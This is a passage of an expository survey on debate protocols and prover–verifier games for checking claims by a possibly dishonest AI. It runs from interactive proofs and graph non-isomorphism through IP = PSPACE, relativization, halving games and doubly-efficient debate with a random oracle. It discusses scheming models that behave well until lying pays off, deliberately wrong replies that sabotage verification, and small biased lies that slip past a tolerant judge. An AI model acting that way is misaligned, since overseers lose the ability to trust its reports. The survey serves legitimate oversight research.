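# Debate protocols and prover–verifier games against a dishonest prover: what is guaranteed, and for which models

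## What does a guarantee against a dishonest prover promise?

Debate protocols and prover–verifier games are procedures for checking the claims of a capable party that may be lying. This party, the *prover*, tries to convince a weaker, trusted party, the *verifier* or judge, that a claim is true. In a debate, two provers argue against each other in front of the judge. In a prover–verifier game, the prover and verifier are usually neural networks that learn by playing. Both procedures grew out of the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists founded in the 1980s. AI safety researchers took up the idea from 2018 on, because people increasingly have to judge AI-generated work that they could not have produced themselves and sometimes cannot read in full. Some of these procedures come with a theorem that the judge reaches the right verdict with a calculable probability, even if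 the prover lies.

Babai and Moran (1988) described the problem through King Arthur, who recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him and has no patience for long arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) puts a language model in Merlin's place. The model drafts a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, and paying a person to read it all carefully to grade one draft during training would be far too expensive.

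Sometimes a lying adviser is harmless because his claim comes with evidence that can be checked. If Merlin says that a 300-digit number is the product of two smaller ones, he can name them and Arthur can multiply. NP is the class of claims that have short proofs a computer can check quickly. Claims that something does *not* exist are often harder to prove this way. If Merlin says that the contract has no flaw, or that two structures cannot be matched up, he often has no similar proof to give Arthur.

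### Coins and questions

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the judge two new abilities, tossing coins and asking questions. Babai independently developed a closely related model, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover sees the results of the coin tosses.

The definition runs as follows. Take claims of the form "$x$ has property $L$", where $x$ is, say, a pair of graphs. The verifier $V$ is a program that tosses coins and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. It exchanges messages with a prover and then accepts or rejects. The procedure is an *interactive proof* for $L$ if two conditions hold:

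- *Completeness*: there exists an honest prover $P$ such that, for every $x$ with the property, $V$ accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: for every $x$ without the property, and for every prover $P^*$ whatsoever, $V$ accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The probabilities of two thirds and one third are conventional. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) explains that the verifier can repeat the conversation many times and take the majority result, which drives the two probabilities towards 1 and 0 exponentially fast.

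Completeness has to hold for only one prover, which follows its instructions, while soundness has to hold against every prover, including one whose designer has read the verifier's program and built the best possible attack on it. The probability in both conditions comes from coin tosses during the conversation, not from assumptions about which questions are likely to arise or how often provers lie. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need only trust its own coins, and need not trust the prover or know its program.

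### Proving that two graphs differ

The standard example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Merlin can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming. To prove that they are not, he would have to rule out all $n!$ possible renamings of the $n$ vertices. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for all non-isomorphic pairs.

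A short conversation does work. Both parties know the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, and Merlin claims that they are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to get a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1. It takes the graph $G_b$, shuffles the names of the vertices at random, and sends the result, $H$, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a bit $c$, its answer to the question of which graph $H$ came from.
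3. The verifier accepts if $c = b$ and rejects otherwise.

Suppose first that the claim is true. Let $G_0$ be a path on four vertices, 1–2–3–4, and let $G_1$ be a star, with vertex 1 joined to 2, 3 and 4. However the verifier shuffles the names, the star has one vertex with three edges and the path has none, so the prover can always tell which graph it received. Telling some large graphs apart may take enormous computing power, but the definition sets no limit on the honest prover's computing power. The prover therefore answers correctly every time, and the verifier accepts with probability 1.

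Now suppose the claim is false. Let $G_0$ be the path 1–2–3–4 again and $G_1$ the path 2–4–1–3. There are 24 ways to shuffle four names and 12 different paths on four named vertices. Whether we start from $G_0$ or $G_1$, each path results from exactly 2 of the 24 shuffles. So if a prover receives, say, 3–1–2–4, that message was equally likely under $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, and it contains no information about the coin.

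In general, if $G_1$ is a renaming $\sigma$ of $G_0$, then shuffling $G_1$ by a random permutation $\pi$ is the same as shuffling $G_0$ by $\pi\sigma$, which is also uniformly random. Hence $\Pr[H \mid b=0] = \Pr[H \mid b=1]$, and by Bayes' rule $\Pr[b=0 \mid H] = 1/2$. No matter how the prover computes its reply from $H$, or how long it takes, the reply matches $b$ with probability at most 1/2.

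If the claim is true, a capable enough prover can work out the coin flip $b$ from $H$. If it is false, the shuffle removes all information about $b$ from $H$, so even the most capable prover can only guess. The coin flip must stay secret, because a prover who could see $b$ could repeat it back and win every time, whether or not the claim was true.

A dishonest prover has a 1/2 chance of passing one round, so a single round is useless as a safeguard. But the verifier can repeat the test with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each round, and accept only if every answer is right. The dishonest prover's chance of passing then falls to 1/4 after two rounds, 1/1,024 after ten, and $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, after twenty. An honest prover still always passes, because it never errs. In the protocol by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends all $m$ shuffled graphs at once, and the bound is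 the same, $2^{-m}$.

They also note that the verifier needs its coins. If the verifier were deterministic, the prover could predict each question and write out the whole conversation beforehand, so interactive proofs would be no more powerful than NP. This protocol also needs the coins to be secret, but Babai and Moran give a different protocol for the same problem in which the prover sees all the coins, and Goldwasser and Sipser proved that such public-coin protocols are in general just as powerful as private-coin ones. Even in a public-coin protocol, the prover must not know the coins before the verifier flips them.

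### Unlimited liars and limited ones

The guarantee in the graph example holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. This is called *statistical soundness*. Many practical protocols have only *computational soundness*, which holds against provers that run in polynomial time. Vadhan reserves the word "proof" for protocols with statistical soundness and calls those with computational soundness "arguments".

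His survey gives an example where the two differ. A prover claims that it can paint the vertices of a graph in three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. It shuffles the colours, puts the colour of each vertex in a locked box, and gives the verifier all the boxes. The verifier picks one edge at random, the prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. If no valid colouring exists, at least one edge fails this check, and over enough repetitions the verifier will almost certainly pick such an edge. Software replaces each box with a cryptographic *commitment*, a message that fixes a value without revealing it. Some commitments are binding only because opening the same one as either red or blue would require a computation that nobody knows how to do quickly. A prover that can do it waits until the verifier has picked an edge,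 opens the two commitments as different colours, and passes every test.

So computational soundness rests on an assumption about what the prover cannot compute, and that assumption is less safe when the prover is a strong AI model. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies named no algorithms, and the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, so the announcement isn't evidence against any particular protocol. But it does show that such an assumption can look sound until something capable enough examines it.

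### Every question, or most questions

The bound of 1/2 per round is a *worst-case guarantee* because it holds for every pair of isomorphic graphs, including pairs chosen by an adversary. An *average-case guarantee* covers a typical question drawn from some distribution, and it can be far easier to obtain.

Graph isomorphism shows how wide the gap between random and worst-case questions can be. Babai, Erdős and Selkow found a fast algorithm that settles isomorphism for almost all random graphs built by tossing a coin for each possible edge, as *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) recounts. Arthur therefore hardly needs Merlin's help on random questions. The best bound for *all* graphs is $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, from *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and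 JafariRaviz, 2026). With a thousand vertices and the hidden constant set to one, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps. The hard cases are graphs in which large groups of vertices look alike under every local test. Coin tosses almost never produce such graphs, but an adversary could search for them.

The distinction matters more for trained models than for graphs, because machine learning mostly optimises averages. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) distinguishes a verifier's expected loss, its error rate averaged over questions, from its worst-case loss, its error rate on its worst question. The paper notes that expected loss is by far the more common objective, but that safety-critical uses would call for the worst case. A verifier that is always right on 999 questions out of 1,000 and always wrong on the last has an expected loss of 0.001 and a worst-case loss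 of 1. If a lie would do real damage on only one question in 10,000, a verifier with an average error of one in 1,000 could still accept a lie on every one of those damaging questions.

### Guarantees that depend on what the prover wants

Unlike interactive proofs, many of the protocols proposed for AI assign the prover payoffs. They guarantee that a player who wants to win the game will be honest, and the strength of this guarantee depends on the solution concept used.

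A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the other player does. Suppose a court questions two witnesses separately and pays each for every statement that matches a recording. Each witness earns the most by telling the truth, whether or not the other lies, so neither needs to predict what the other will do.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* gives a weaker guarantee. One player commits to a strategy first, and the other responds as well as it can. Suppose a contractor gains 1 by submitting a false report that nobody checks, loses 4 if an inspector checks it, and gets 0 for an honest report. If the inspector commits to checking one report in four, a false report is worth $\frac{3}{4}\cdot 1 - \frac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = -\frac{1}{4}$ on average, so the contractor does better by being honest. If the inspector checks only one in ten, a false report is worth $\frac{9}{10} - \frac{4}{10} = \frac{1}{2}$,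 so the contractor does better by lying. Honesty is best only if the inspector commits to checking often enough, so it is not a dominant strategy. An inspector who has seen only honest reports will be tempted to save the cost of checking.

Hammond and Adam-Day use a cautious version of the concept for training. Where several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader assumes the follower will choose the one that is worst for the leader. The guarantee still holds only if the follower is pursuing the payoffs in the model. If a contractor has some other reason to submit a false report, and that reason is worth more to it than the fine, it will submit the report and go undetected three times in four. In the twenty-round graph protocol, by contrast, a lying prover succeeds about once in a million attempts, whatever its incentives.

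### How much a weak judge can check

Interactive proofs like the graph protocol exist for a much larger class of problems. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, proved the theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it runs. Babai told the story of the burst of results that led to this theorem as a fable about Merlin and Arthur in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*.

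If a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could work out the answer, even over an astronomically long time, then a fast judge that can flip coins can check that answer in a fairly short conversation with a prover it does not trust. For example, suppose a board game lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move. A computer can find out who wins under perfect play by trying every line of play while remembering only the current one. This takes little memory but up to $2^{100}$ lines, about $10^{30}$. The judge can check the result without going through them. According to Vadhan, researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, so a judge that flips coins and converses with a prover can check far more than one that only reads written proofs.

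Two conditions limit the theorem's use for AI. First, the honest prover may need to do the astronomically long computation itself. Second, the theorem fails if the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) stresses.

### Why soundness appeals to people worried about scheming

A *scheming model* is an AI model that behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other aims later. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. We would expect a thousand honest answers from an honest model, but also from a scheming model that is waiting for a question where lying would further its aims.

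Soundness covers every prover $P^*$, including one that has told the truth 999 times and lies on the thousandth, so it does not rely on a track record. The bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is the same on the thousandth occasion as on the first. The verifier does not need to know the prover's goals or inspect its internal workings. If a theorem of this sort applied to AI models in practice, overseers could use a model's answers without assuming anything about its motives, which is more than any behavioural test offers.

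However, the guarantee protects only against accepting false claims. Completeness assumes that the prover cooperates, which no theorem can compel. A scheming model that deliberately gives wrong replies in the graph protocol will make the verifier reject a true claim. Goldwasser and colleagues built this asymmetry into the definition, so acceptance is strong evidence for the claim, but rejection may mean only that the prover was incompetent or unwilling.

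Soundness theorems rest on very different assumptions, and three questions reveal the differences. The answers are short for the graph protocol.

1. *What may the liar do?* It may use unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier's program. It may not see the coin.
2. *What must the honest party be able to do?* It must tell any two non-isomorphic graphs apart, a task for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.
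3. *What must the judge be like?* It must shuffle names, toss fair coins, keep them secret and compare two bits without making mistakes. It does not have to know anything else about graphs.

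## Why do claims that rest on human judgement seem to need two competing provers?

In the graph protocol, the verifier can carry out every step of its test, because it only shuffles names and compares bits. Nobody can write a test like that for the claim that a contract has no flaw, because what counts as a flaw depends on how a competent reader would understand each passage. We can ask such a reader, but we have no program that computes their answer.

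Theorists represent the reader by an *oracle*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as a function $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question of $l$ bits and returns one bit, yes or no. A computation can write down a question $z$ and receive $\mathcal{O}(z)$ in one step, but it cannot see how the oracle reaches its answer. The computation stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle stands for human judgement and anything else that a model can only query, such as a search engine or a camera. The provers and the verifier can all query the oracle, but with very different amounts of effort. A language model does so by predicting what a person would say. The verifier has to ask a person, so the number of its queries measures the human effort the protocol requires.

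A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Most theorems of complexity theory relativize, but IP = PSPACE does not, and this was clear from the start. Fortnow recounts the history in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. In 1986 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims of the form "no counterexample exists" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that such claims exist without an oracle too. Three years later Fortnow, Lund, Karloff and Nisan proved the conjecture false. The oracle construction was still correct, so the new proof had to contain a step that fails when the parties have access to that oracle.

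### Why a black box breaks the proof

That step turns logic into algebra by writing true as 1 and false as 0, and replacing "$x$ or $y$" with the polynomial $f(x,y) = x + y - xy$. The polynomial agrees with the logic when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers, where the verifier does its testing.

Suppose the prover claims that three of the four settings of $x$ and $y$ make "$x$ or $y$" true. It sends the polynomial $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = x + 1$, and the verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 3$. A liar who claims that all four settings work has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as $h(x) = 2$. The verifier, working modulo 101, picks a random number $r$ from 0 to 100 and compares the line's value at $r$ with $f(r,0) + f(r,1)$. Two different lines agree in at most one place, so the verifier misses the lie with probability at most 1/101.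 The verifier could have tried all four settings here, but with a hundred variables it repeats this step once for each variable instead of trying all $2^{100}$ settings.

Suppose the random number is 57. The verifier then has to evaluate "57 or 0", which is meaningless in logic but easy to compute with arithmetic, since $f(57,0) = 57$. If the formula includes a call to a human reader, the verifier would have to ask the reader about a passage whose first bit is 57. No such passage exists, so the reader can't answer.

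Fortnow supported this diagnosis by proving that IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle also gives answers at the extra points. Those answers come from extending its yes-or-no answers to a polynomial, and human judgement comes with no such extension.

A cleverer proof would not help, because Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each answer. Their argument uses parity, as when a prover claims that a careful reader would object to an odd number of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) passages in an archive. A computer that can query the reader needs hardly any memory to check this claim, since it can go through the passages and track only whether the count of objections so far is odd or even.

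Now take any verifier that talks to the prover and then asks the reader about at most 1,000 passages. Some passage $q$ has a chance $Q(q)$ of at most 1,000 in 1,048,576, about 0.1%, of being among them. Flip the reader's verdict on $q$, and the true claim becomes false. A liar can still send exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent before the flip, and the verifier notices nothing unless it happens to ask about $q$. Hence

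$$\Pr[\text{accept after the flip}] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{accept before the flip}] - Q(q).$$

A verifier that accepts the true claim with probability 2/3 therefore accepts the false one with probability at least 0.665, about twice the soundness limit.

The parity of a reader's objections is rarely useful to know, but Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for claims that something does not exist, such as "this contract has no flaw". If one passage in the archive is flawed, 1,000 randomly chosen questions miss it 99.9% of the time. Their results also apply to several provers who cooperate but cannot talk to one another, so adding provers on the same side does not solve the problem.

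The *PCP theorem* also fails relative to some oracles. It guarantees that any claim in NP has a specially encoded proof that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which, for any fixed $k$, reading even $n^k$ bits of the proof is not enough to check some claims. Requiring soundness only against dishonest provers with limited computing power does not help either. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that with a random oracle there are computations of $t$ steps for which the number of queries the verifier makes must grow in proportion to $t$. Single-prover protocols exist for some kinds of oracle and for computations that tolerate a few wrong answers.

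The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute has drawn a general rule from this, which Chen and colleagues quote, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is a heuristic, because techniques that do not relativize are often stronger and somebody may yet find a way to use them here. It concerns verifiers that depend on something like human judgement, and algebraic techniques can be used again where a program can check the answer. A result that relativizes may still be useless, because an oracle shared by everyone represents human intuition and its limits, while an AI model may rely on intuitions of its own that it cannot spell out for anyone to check.

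### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other in a zero-sum game. Each model answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The models may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to lie. After training, people can use the opening answer without holding the debate.

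Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, with each debater picking the point that the other is least able to answer, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. The method depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question for any given setting.

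In theory, the gain comes from alternating moves. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure, which runs in polynomial time. If one model may offer evidence $x$ on a question $q$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which is the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with an objection $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means that some evidence survives every objection. The judge can now easily check a claim that the contract has no flaw, because an opponent who knows of a flaw can point to it. With polynomially many turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

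Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which two players took turns revealing. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The players could not misreport a pixel, and they found their moves by a tree search with full access to the judge, so the result is better evidence about near-optimal play than about what trained debaters would do.

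### The halving game

The protocol that shows most clearly how debate reaches PSPACE also relies on commitment. Alice claims to know the result of a long computation, and Bob disputes it. Alice has to say what state the computation was in at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left, and the judge checks that step.

The parity question that the single prover could not handle is a good test. Suppose there are eight passages and the reader would object to the third and the sixth, so the true final tally is "even", but Alice claims it is "odd".

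| Round | Passages in dispute | Alice's midpoint statement | True tally | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | odd after passage 4 | odd | 5–8 |
| 2 | 5–8 | odd after passage 6 | even | 5–6 |
| 3 | 5–6 | odd after passage 5 | odd | 6 |

Alice has now committed to "odd" both before and after passage 6, so she is claiming that the reader has no objection to it. The judge asks the reader about only this passage, learns that the reader does object, and rules against Alice.

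If Alice had told the truth about passage 6 in round 2, Bob would have moved to passages 7 and 8, where she would have had to invent an objection. Bob can always catch her because each disputed stretch starts from a correct tally and ends in a false one. If her midpoint is right, the second half contains an error, and if it is wrong, the first half does. An honest Alice is safe because all her statements are true, so the last step is correct whichever half Bob picks.

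Eight passages take three rounds, and the archive's 1,048,576 take twenty. The judge asks the reader one question instead of a million, and the right side always wins, without any use of randomness. Irving and colleagues use the same method for counting primes, where the judge tests only one number, and for simulating a physical process.

A computation with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it stays polynomial. Each state Alice reports fits in the computation's memory. If the last step consults the oracle, the judge consults it too. The argument doesn't require anyone to look inside the box or evaluate it at 57, so it holds for every oracle. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle can work out who wins by going through all possible debates one at a time. Debate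 with a polynomial-time judge is therefore exactly PSPACE, with or without an oracle. The computation must not ask the oracle exponentially long questions, since a polynomial-time judge could not write them down. This condition comes from Fortnow's discussion of alternating computations.

The mathematics predates the AI proposal. Complexity theorists had long studied *alternation*, in which "there exists" and "for all" moves alternate, and knew that polynomial time with alternation equals PSPACE. Feige and Kilian put two competing provers in front of a polynomial-time verifier in 1997, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, and used algebra to shorten the conversation, which made the result non-relativizing. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a cloud computing client that gives the same job to several servers and gets the correct result as long as one of them is honest. The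 protocol takes logarithmically many rounds and relies on cryptographic hash functions, so its soundness is computational. A prototype for Windows programs ran on commercial cloud servers.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge can answer one question quickly, but may not save much time if they must also follow a long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge must read to decide correctly.

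In a debate over a question that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can answer, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits in total, $\log_2 s$ for the gate's number and three for Alice's values of its output and two inputs. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

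The judge's procedure in a longer debate is also a circuit, so the debaters can argue about that circuit in the same way. The judge then needs to read only $O(\log n)$ bits to decide any question in PSPACE, where $n$ is the length of the question. This number can't be much lower, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than $2^{\ell}$ different positions. An answer that depends on every bit of the question therefore requires at least about $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge toss coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

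For an input of a million bits, the paper's lower bound on how much the judge must read is about 20 bits. The upper bound depends on how complicated the judge's procedure is. For a circuit of $n^2$ gates it is about 43 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

These figures apply to a judge whose procedure is known gate by gate. When the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge has to read the passage before asking about it. Even a small number of human judgements can therefore require a lot of reading if the passages are long. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, found that with a random oracle no fixed power $n^k$ of debate bits is enough for every claim. Their counterexample uses oracle questions longer than $n^k$. The 2026 paper leaves open how much work queries about human values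 require.

### What the theorem asks of the honest side

All these results protect the judge from one liar, who may use any strategy and unlimited computing power, but only if the liar faces an honest opponent who plays well. One wrong choice by the opponent, whether by mistake or on purpose, is enough to let the liar win. In the eight-passage example, suppose Bob had disputed passages 1–4 in the first round. Alice's tally for that half was true, so she could have defended it truthfully to the end and won with a false claim.

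To choose correctly, Bob must know the true state at every midpoint. In the archive this means predicting the reader's verdict on half a million passages before his first move, and for the hardest questions in PSPACE it means exponentially many steps. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the connection to complexity theory an analogy and do not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. They also warn that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Training one network to play both sides would help keep them matched.

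The halving game also needs a computation that gives the same result every time. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes herself so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no faulty step to point to. This is a problem when the computation relies on human judgement, because a reader may well give two different answers to the same question.

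The judge has less to do than either debater, but must do it correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference, full of terms unfamiliar to the judge. The debaters agree that a construction is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the construction is unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that she is wrong. But if the judge disbelieves a premise that both debaters accept, her opponent Bob can argue correctly and still lose.

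## Can an honest debater with limited computing power beat an unlimited liar?

In the halving game, an honest Bob may have to follow exponentially many steps of a computation, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if a protocol assumes honest debaters have unlimited computing power, they may be able to win only by a brute-force search of all possible solutions. Their 2023 paper on *doubly-efficient debate* limits the honest debater's computing power but not the liar's. The honest debater can still win, provided it can write out the whole argument step by step.

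### Who may compute how much

Let $M$ be a set of instructions that answers a question in $T$ steps, some of which consult human judgement. Alice argues that the answer is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A debate protocol tells an honest Alice, an honest Bob and the judge $V$ what to do. Its cost consists of the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number $q$ of questions that the judge puts to the oracle. The protocol must meet two conditions, for some $c$ above 1/2 and some $s$ below 1/2:

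- *Completeness*: if the right answer is yes and Alice is honest, the judge rules for Alice with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if the right answer is no and Bob is honest, the judge rules for Alice with probability at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

In both conditions, the dishonest debater has unlimited computing time. The protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single oracle query. The number $q$ must grow more slowly than the question's length, and ideally stays constant.

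Completeness is a stronger guarantee in a doubly-efficient debate than in an interactive proof, where an uncooperative prover can make the verifier reject a true claim. In the debate, an honest Alice gets a true claim accepted whatever Bob does. Neither completeness nor soundness covers a debate in which both sides lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also restate the definition as a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge rules for her. In this game, the debater with the right answer has a polynomial-time strategy that wins more than half the time against every opponent. This is their reason for training two models against each other under such rules. The theorem guarantees that this strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

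### Finding one wrong line

If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the halving game already meets the definition. An honest Alice runs $M$ once, and an honest Bob simulates a number of steps proportional to $T$. The judge reads one midpoint state per round and checks a single step at the end. This takes the judge little time if the computation needs little memory, like the running tally in the archive. If $M$ runs for a million steps and keeps a million bits in memory, say a long contract with notes, the judge reads about twenty states of a million bits each. The judge's time is proportional to $S \log T$, where $S$ is the memory $M$ needs. The best known protocol with one prover and no oracle takes the judge time proportional to $S^2$ times some power of $\log T$.

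A judge who may read selectively can do better. Alice writes out the entire transcript of $M$, one entry per step. Bob names one entry he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step. If the step calls for human judgement, the judge asks the oracle.

In the earlier example of the archive of eight passages, the reader objects to passages 3 and 6, and Alice falsely claims that the final tally is odd. She writes the tally after each passage as even, even, odd, odd, odd, odd, odd, odd. Bob names passage 6. The judge sees "odd" both before and after it, asks the reader, learns that the reader objects, and rules against Alice. The debate takes one round instead of three.

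Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice here, because the instructions have only one correct transcript, and it ends in "even". Any transcript that ends in "odd" contains at least one entry that doesn't follow from the entries before it. Bob finds such an entry by running $M$ himself and looking for the first place where his transcript differs from Alice's.

The paper proves this result under a rule called *cross-examination*, which lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies of either debater that cannot communicate with one another. With a language model, one can run several copies, or query the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context. A copy of Alice that has not seen Bob's objection can't adapt its answer to it, so a lie has to be consistent across copies. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020 and showed that,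 when the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of claims with exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it only so that the judge need not read the whole transcript.

The circuit debate from the previous section works the same way, with gates in place of steps. Its bounds assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list the case of limited computing power as an open problem.

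*Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, by Ceresa and Sánchez, describes dispute games over formal computations that some blockchain systems already use. *Optimistic rollups* treat a computation as valid unless a challenger disputes it. The two sides then play a game that produces evidence small enough for the main blockchain to check with little computation. A program can check the disputed step in those systems, whereas a debate about a contract may end in a question that a person has to answer.

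### Tossing a coin with an opponent

People disagree about such questions, so a theorem that assumes each question always gets the same answer does not cover them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the oracle to answer at random, as if it picked a person from the population and reported that person's verdict, so each question has some probability of a yes. The result of $M$ is then random too, and they require it to be right with probability above 2/3.

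In the halving game, Alice could pick the random outcomes to suit herself. The new protocol prevents this by making her state a probability before the answer is drawn at random.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the models a plan in ordinary language. They must search the literature, discard every study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. They then pool the results with a standard statistical model and look for reasons why the studies differ. This plan is $M$. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that instruction is a query to the oracle.

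Suppose Alice has reached one particular study.

1. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would find a clear flaw in it, say 3/4.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. Honest copies pick uniformly at random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33.
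4. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the transcript records a flaw. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, it does so here, and Alice leaves the study out.
5. Bob, who has made his own estimate of the probability, either lets the debate continue or aborts it.
6. If Bob aborts, the judge puts the question about this study to many people. If the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the whole debate, and otherwise Bob wins.
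7. If Bob never aborts, the last entry of the transcript is the verdict.

The coin toss in steps 2 to 4 is fair as long as one of the two numbers is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it. A liar who always picks 0.9 achieves nothing, because adding 0.9 to a uniform number and dropping the whole-number part gives another uniform number. The copies must be isolated for this to work. If Alice's copy knew the other number was 0.62, it could reply with 0.30. The result would be 0.92, the transcript would record no flaw, and Alice could keep a bad study that suited her.

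Bob can abort only once, because aborting ends the debate. If he aborts when Alice's probability was accurate, the judge's sample will confirm it at least 98% of the time, and Bob then loses. If he overlooks a serious lie, no later step makes up for it.

### Many small lies

No sample is exact, so the judge has to tolerate small differences between Alice's probability and the share of people who agree. Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in the same direction, never by enough to lose a dispute. Over a million steps, these errors could add up to a false conclusion.

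The theorem excludes this with a condition on $M$. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the true oracle and $\mathcal{O}'$ any other. The instructions are *K-Lipschitz* at $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every input $x$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| \;\le\; K\cdot\max_z\left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the final result may shift by at most $K$ percentage points.

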